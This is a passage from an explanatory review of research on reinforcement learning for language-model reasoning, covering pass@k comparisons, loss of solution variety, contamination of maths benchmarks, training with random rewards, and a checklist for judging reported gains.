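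Yue and colleagues checked for sound reasoning by reading solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any working. The base model then had at least one sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

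Even careful readers can miss errors. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about 900 residents who own various items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The model also uses the right formula, so it was hardly guessing blindly, but a strict check of the reasoning would reject the solution.

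The programming results are a better reply to the objection, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. The programming curves follow the same pattern as those for maths. Lucky guesses may therefore exaggerate what base models can do, especially on AIME, but they don't explain the whole effect.

### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that the models were trained too little and on too narrow a set of problems. *ProRL* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite, argues that long and carefully controlled reinforcement learning on varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base model never solved.

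More training on the same kind of problem has the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
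| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The researchers also trained the model with five other algorithms. Across all six, pass@256 on Omni-MATH ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six ended slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six ended above it on MATH-500. So the paper's results don't support the claim that reinforcement learning always reduces what a model can solve in many attempts.

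These runs used only one kind of problem, so they can't refute *ProRL*. They do show that longer training alone isn't enough to add new abilities. If *ProRL* is right that training can add them, task variety or the way the training is controlled must matter.

### Overtraining

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the late decline. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. Further updates can make the model solve the problem more reliably, but they also narrow the range of solutions it produces, and it can lose rare solutions to other problems.

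If a model solves a problem in only one of eight rollouts, its true success rate may be much lower than one in eight if that success was lucky. Yuan and colleagues allow for this and estimate that a problem with no correct rollouts in eight has about 32 times as much potential to raise pass@256 as a problem with one.

In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math was trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

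Training can add abilities even when the average falls, because a model can learn to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. To test this, the researchers gave the trained model 256 attempts at each of 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 of its own attempts.

| Previously unsolved problems | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
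| Solved at least once | 70 | 38 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

Most of these successes are weak evidence that training added abilities. If training had changed nothing, a problem with one success in the combined 512 attempts would have a 50% chance of that success coming after training. With five successes, the chance that all of them would come after training is 3%. Only three problems meet that standard at either point, and with hundreds of problems in the test, a few such cases could be luck. The evidence for losses is much stronger. After 20 passes, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

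Yuan and colleagues also updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout. Ordinary GRPO can't do this because it compares each attempt with the others in its group, so they instead gave every failed attempt a reward of −1. Each update makes the sampled wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including any correct solution. On two harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above that of the base model, so a model can improve by training on problems even when none of its sampled attempts are correct.

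The full method gives most of the weight to problems with few or no correct rollouts and ignores those that the model solves in at least half its attempts. It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 75.6%, slightly below GRPO's 77.5%. Its pass@256 was 96.6%, compared with 96.2% for the base model and 93.0% for GRPO. On the two other large benchmarks, its pass@256 was also within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems in a single training run. These results are good evidence that training can improve pass@1 without losing rare solutions, but weaker evidence that it adds many new ones.

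### Curricula with a teacher's help

Cai and colleagues try to make unsolved problems solvable before applying reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems so that it sometimes succeeds on similar ones. They then train it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

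They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems they had previously solved.

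The starting scores make these gains hard to trust. The paper reports a pass@256 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 of 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 12.2% on AIME 2025, but Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for the base model of that size over four years of AIME. Random guessing would score well above 12.2% with 256 attempts. Another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, starts at 15.2% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8%. Many attempts probably ended without a usable answer, and training that fixed this would look as if it had expanded the model's abilities. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores for the same trained model on MATH-500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

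The method combines reinforcement learning with a little distillation, since each model received between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total. The paper doesn't test how much the models would improve from these solutions without the curriculum. If the gains are real, they support the idea that a little distillation can give a model new abilities for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

### Where variety is lost

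A model could lose a solution because it no longer starts it, or because it starts it but can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, use Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, to tell these cases apart. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, which is impossible for most maths problems. They group the solutions by their first number and operation. For example, with 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 begin with "4 ×".

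The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model during PPO training. The last column gives the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

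Training first increased the number of puzzles the model could solve and then reduced it, though the number stayed above the base model's. Much of the early gain may come from learning the answer format, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format. After step 50, the model became more accurate but found fewer solutions. Even among puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, its solutions were less varied at step 275.

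The drop in probability was mostly at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li measured how much less likely each token in complete solutions had become during training, and found that the drop per token was 16 times as large before the first operation as after it. They then gave the fully trained model only an opening, such as "4 ×", from a group of solutions that it rarely began. It completed a solution from that group 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. At step 50, the model did so 11.3% of the time when given the same kind of opening. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

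This suggests a way to recover some variety that takes little compute. Zhou and Li averaged the parameters in the later layers of the trained model with those from step 50, and the share of solutions found rose by 37% with no loss in pass@1. Telling the model to try other methods didn't help.

Countdown is unusual because the first step largely determines which solutions remain possible. The researchers found that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed a similar loss of variety in their first calculation on six maths benchmarks. The models also had difficulty finishing solutions to these longer problems. The loss isn't inevitable, since a version of OLMo 3 that went through fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning kept the variety of its first steps.

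### Which decisions change

If reinforcement learning only made a model's likely solutions more likely, a sampling method that does the same without training should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's method, which had come close to GRPO on MATH-500. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, it raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling, while GRPO scored 23.1%. The test capped attempts at 8,192 tokens, and the method left more of them without an answer, so a higher limit might help it.

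Zhang and colleagues then combined the base model with its trained version. At each position, the program compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples a token from the base model as usual. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

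Even 4% of a typical attempt of about 6,200 tokens is still around 250 tokens. About three quarters of the changes in the attempts the researchers examined replaced one ordinary word with another. Some changes were clearly useful, as when the trained model wrote "Wait" after a total and then checked for double counting.

Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%, but "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. Most of the trained model's gain came from later choices that depended on the particular solution, not from the words themselves.

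This helps explain another argument by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models assign a high average probability to the tokens in trained models' solutions and concluded that the base models could already produce these solutions. But an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. In a 1,000-token solution, ten tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would barely change the average but would make the whole solution 10^30 times less likely. The test also covered only two problems.

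The combined model kept much of the base model's variety. At k = 256, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. A model can therefore make the choices that reinforcement learning teaches and still produce a wide range of solutions, even if the trained model produces a narrower range. Running both models at every step makes the method too slow for everyday use.

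### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether a solution has any probability under the base model, whether a user can find it within a practical number of attempts, and whether the model gives it on the first attempt.

Sampling can't settle whether a solution has any probability. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so the base model can in principle write every solution, including ones too unlikely to find in practice. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row make a success rate above about 1.2% unlikely, but a lower rate remains possible. The experiments with Qwen models also removed the least likely tokens at each step, so a solution that needs one of them could never appear. No one has proven, at any model size, either that reinforcement learning creates new solutions or that it can't.

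Whether a trained model outperforms its base model at a practical number of attempts depends on the problems. Yuan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its GRPO-trained version between four and eight attempts on MATH-500, and at about 16 on AIME 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the trained models were still 7 to 9 points ahead at 64 attempts. Longer training on a narrow set of problems tends to shift the comparison in the base model's favour. The evidence covers models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most of it is from Qwen models and maths. On-policy distillation has shown a similar limit in students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which never did better with one attempt after training than with many attempts before it.

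Reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's first attempt, and the evidence covers models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one attempt from the trained model was about as good as the best of four from the base model. A user without a verifier can't tell which of those four is right, so the improvement is real for most users even if the base model could already find the solution.

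## How evaluation can overstate the gains

Training raises first-attempt accuracy, but often by less than published scores suggest. A lucky test run, test problems that were in the pretraining data, or an underestimated starting score can inflate the reported gain.

### Chance on a 30-problem test

If a model scores 50% on a year's 30 AIME problems, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9.1 percentage points. Part of this error comes from which problems were on the exam, and part from luck in the model's attempts.

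Suppose a model taking a 30-problem test solves half of the problems in 90% of its attempts and the other half in 10%. With one attempt per problem, the choice of problems contributes 7.3 points of standard error and the variation between attempts contributes 5.5. Averaging 64 attempts per problem reduces the error from attempts to 0.7 points, but the error from the choice of problems stays at 7.3. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the standard error of 9.1 points comes entirely from the choice of problems, and repeated sampling doesn't reduce it. On MATH-500, the standard error at 50% accuracy is only 2.2 points.

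Testing two models on the same exam removes some of the error in comparing them. Suppose training adds 30 points on a third of the problems and nothing on the rest. The average gain is then 10 points, with a standard error of 2.6 if the models attempt each problem many times.

Picking the best of several results increases the error due to luck. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good copies of a model during training and tests each once on AIME, where scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 8 points above the copies' true accuracy.

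### Standardised tests of published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to training. They tested nine models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the software's random choices. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. Changing the temperature also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on five computer clusters changed one Open-RS model's score by up to 8 points, though chance may account for some of that.

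They then retested published models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of these models' scores before and after training.

| Trained model | Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1 student, 1.5 billion | RL | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% | 84.9% → 84.2% |
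| FastCuRL | R1 student, 1.5 billion | RL | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% | 84.9% → 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | R1 student, 1.5 billion | RL | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | RL | 20.7% → 22.7% | 8.7% → 10.7% | 64.3% → 76.9% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | RL | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% | 64.3% → 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | RL | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
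| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RL | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 12.3% → 19.0% | 7.3% → 21.0% | 77.1% → 80.8% |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% | 77.1% → 88.3% |

Open-RS3's published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 fell to 29.7% when retested, about the same as its starting model. Of the models first distilled from R1, Hochlehnert and colleagues consider only DeepScaleR's gains robust. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, about three times the standard error from random sampling. FastCuRL did nearly as well on two of the three tests in the table, so the difference between the two models isn't clear-cut.

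Reinforcement learning helped base models more clearly, especially on MATH-500. But when re-evaluated on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored 28.0%, well below the 43.3% that Liu and colleagues had reported from a single attempt per problem. The SimpleRL-Zoo model scored 22.7%, close to the 24.0% that Zeng and colleagues had reported as an average over 32 attempts.

The fine-tuned models improved on both AIME exams, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on solution traces generalises better than reinforcement learning. The table is a poor test of that because the two fine-tuned models learned from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger teacher, and could write up to 32,768 tokens in the test, while the Qwen2.5-Math models could write only 4,096. They also blame reinforcement learning for gains that appeared on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. For Qwen2.5-Math, another possible cause is that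 the base model saw the older exam during pretraining, since it itself scores 12 points lower on the newer one.

### Completing problems from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by checking whether models could reproduce the rest of a problem from its beginning. In one example, a Qwen2.5 model received the first few words of a question about how many whole numbers have a certain property. It wrote the rest of the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

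| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 base, 8 billion | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 base, 14 billion | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 finished, 14 billion | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

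On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems from May 2025, every model in the table scored 0.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included many MATH-500 problems and some from AIME 2024. The newer Qwen3 base models are contaminated too, and the larger ones reproduce more of the test problems. The finished Qwen3 models reproduce much less, but this may only be because further training made them less likely to continue a question.

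Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the shortened MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and the Llama base model 2.4%, but the Llama base model is a poor comparison because it answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer one, with 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones correct. Its 15.0% shows that models can sometimes get the right answer without having memorised the problem, but Qwen's 53.6% is far too high to explain that way.

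To see whether reinforcement learning works on problems that no model could have memorised, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Many answers were long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been 0. They used

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. An answer of 100.4 instead of 100 earns about 0.80. The average reward on 300 other expressions rose steadily and passed what the untrained model had reached with the best of 16 attempts. So contamination can't account for everything reinforcement learning does for Qwen models, though long arithmetic is a much narrower skill than competition maths. Fresh contest problems, like those in VibeThinker-3B's LeetCode test, are a better check of broader ability.

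### Training with random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the correct rewards with ones that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. One version rewarded each rollout at random, with a probability of 50%. Another used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

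| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Any answer in a marked box | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, which was newer than all the models, correct rewards clearly helped Qwen more than the other rewards, which changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

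Shao and colleagues think this training revives useful habits from pretraining, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code and making up the output. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy on each kind of answer had not changed, this increase would have raised the total score by 10 points, to about 59%. More frequent use of code therefore explains perhaps half of the training's effect. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but cut the score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

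Random rewards are as likely to give a rollout a positive advantage as a negative one, so it is less obvious why they would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability rises above an upper limit, updates can only lower it, and once it falls below a lower limit, they can only raise it. For a token that starts at 0.5, the usual limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward effect remains and likely tokens tend to become likelier. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

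Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this bias is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because these produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean the effect isn't limited to contaminated Qwen models.

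Another explanation is that training makes the model recall memorised answers. On the random arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong rewards, it gave higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo didn't show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to particular layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. However, they treated every question that changed from wrong to right as memorised, and some may have changed because the model wrote more code.

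### Random rewards on new problems

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining and trained them on newly generated school maths problems. A copy from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. The next copy, already trained on another 5 billion tokens of text with more emphasis on particular tasks, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards, because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

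This effect was very unstable. Across 12 copies from the later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two copies on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the rollouts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Both copies had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the explanation by Chen and colleagues can't account for the difference. In another test, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed it.

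The later copy apparently already had skills that almost any training on maths-like prompts could bring out. Some of the gain may be little more than learning to give answers in the required form. The starting score of 2.5% on school maths is suspiciously low, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

Correct rewards still worked far better than random ones on OLMo's new problems, and only they gave steady gains on random arithmetic. But the experiments undermine the common practice of citing a benchmark gain as evidence that a reward works. Random rewards add 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, so a 20-point gain from a new training method doesn't show that its reward teaches the model anything. Correct rewards add 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards.

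### Unfair baselines

The starting score of 49.4% is doubtful. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% with Qwen's chat template, a fixed layout for questions and replies that the base model had not learned to use, and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, and training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%. Compared with 72.2%, random rewards added nothing and correct rewards added about 6 points, although the trained models might also have scored higher without the template. Karan and Du used a similarly low baseline of 49.6% for this model when they tested their sampling method.

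A prompt can raise a model's score even when it is irrelevant to the problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on the same project, describes one that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Training with random rewards added only slightly more.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores before training that were well below those from Alibaba or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They suggest fixes that require no training, such as including worked examples in the prompt to show the model the answer format, or using a better program to extract answers.

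Training can raise a model's score by teaching it to format its answers, without improving its reasoning. Suppose a base model solves 60% of problems but puts only half of its answers in the required box. The checker counts the unboxed answers as wrong, so the model scores 30%. If training teaches it to box 98% of its answers, the score rises to about 59% with no change in its reasoning. Similarly, if a token limit cuts off 30% of the model's attempts before they reach an answer, training that only shortens them will raise the score. This may still be useful, even though the model reasons no better.

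These effects can be large. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 3.0% on MATH-500 in tests by Shao and colleagues, 3.3% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and 29.6% in tests by Zeng and colleagues. Standardised tests can also underestimate a model. Zeng and colleagues reported that this model scored 59.0% after reinforcement learning, but it scored only 12.0% in the standardised test. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the shared prompt or answer checker probably didn't suit the model.

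Copying the starting model's score from another report is risky for the same reason. Dang and Ngo did this for their Open-RS models, which appeared to gain 8 to 9 points on OlympiadBench. Almost all of that gain came from the difference in testing. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all four models the same way, the starting model scored 52.4% and the trained ones 51.8% to 53.7%.

### What to check in a claimed gain

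Hariri and colleagues recommend treating a score as a property of the whole test setup, including the prompt, sampling settings, token limit and answer checker, and not just of the model. A reader can check a reported gain as follows:

- **The starting score.** The researchers should have measured it themselves, with a prompt that suits the untrained model. A score far below other published figures for the same model is a warning sign.
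- **Missing answers.** The paper should report how many attempts had no readable answer or hit the token limit, before and after training. If that share fell sharply, much of the gain may have come from there.
- **The number of problems and attempts.** Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME, with the variation reported. More exams are better still, because extra runs can't correct for an unusual set of 30 problems.
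- **Repeated training.** Testing one trained model many times doesn't show whether the method would work again. In the OLMo experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed ended more than 50 points apart.
- **How the researchers chose the final model.** They should have used separate problems to choose it, not the test whose score they report.
- **New problems.** At least one test should be newer than the base model's training data. For Qwen2.5 models, a gain on AIME 2025 is better evidence than one on MATH-500 or AIME 2024.
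- **Other model families and a random-reward run.** The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both. If random rewards do about as well as the proposed ones, the gain says little about the new method.
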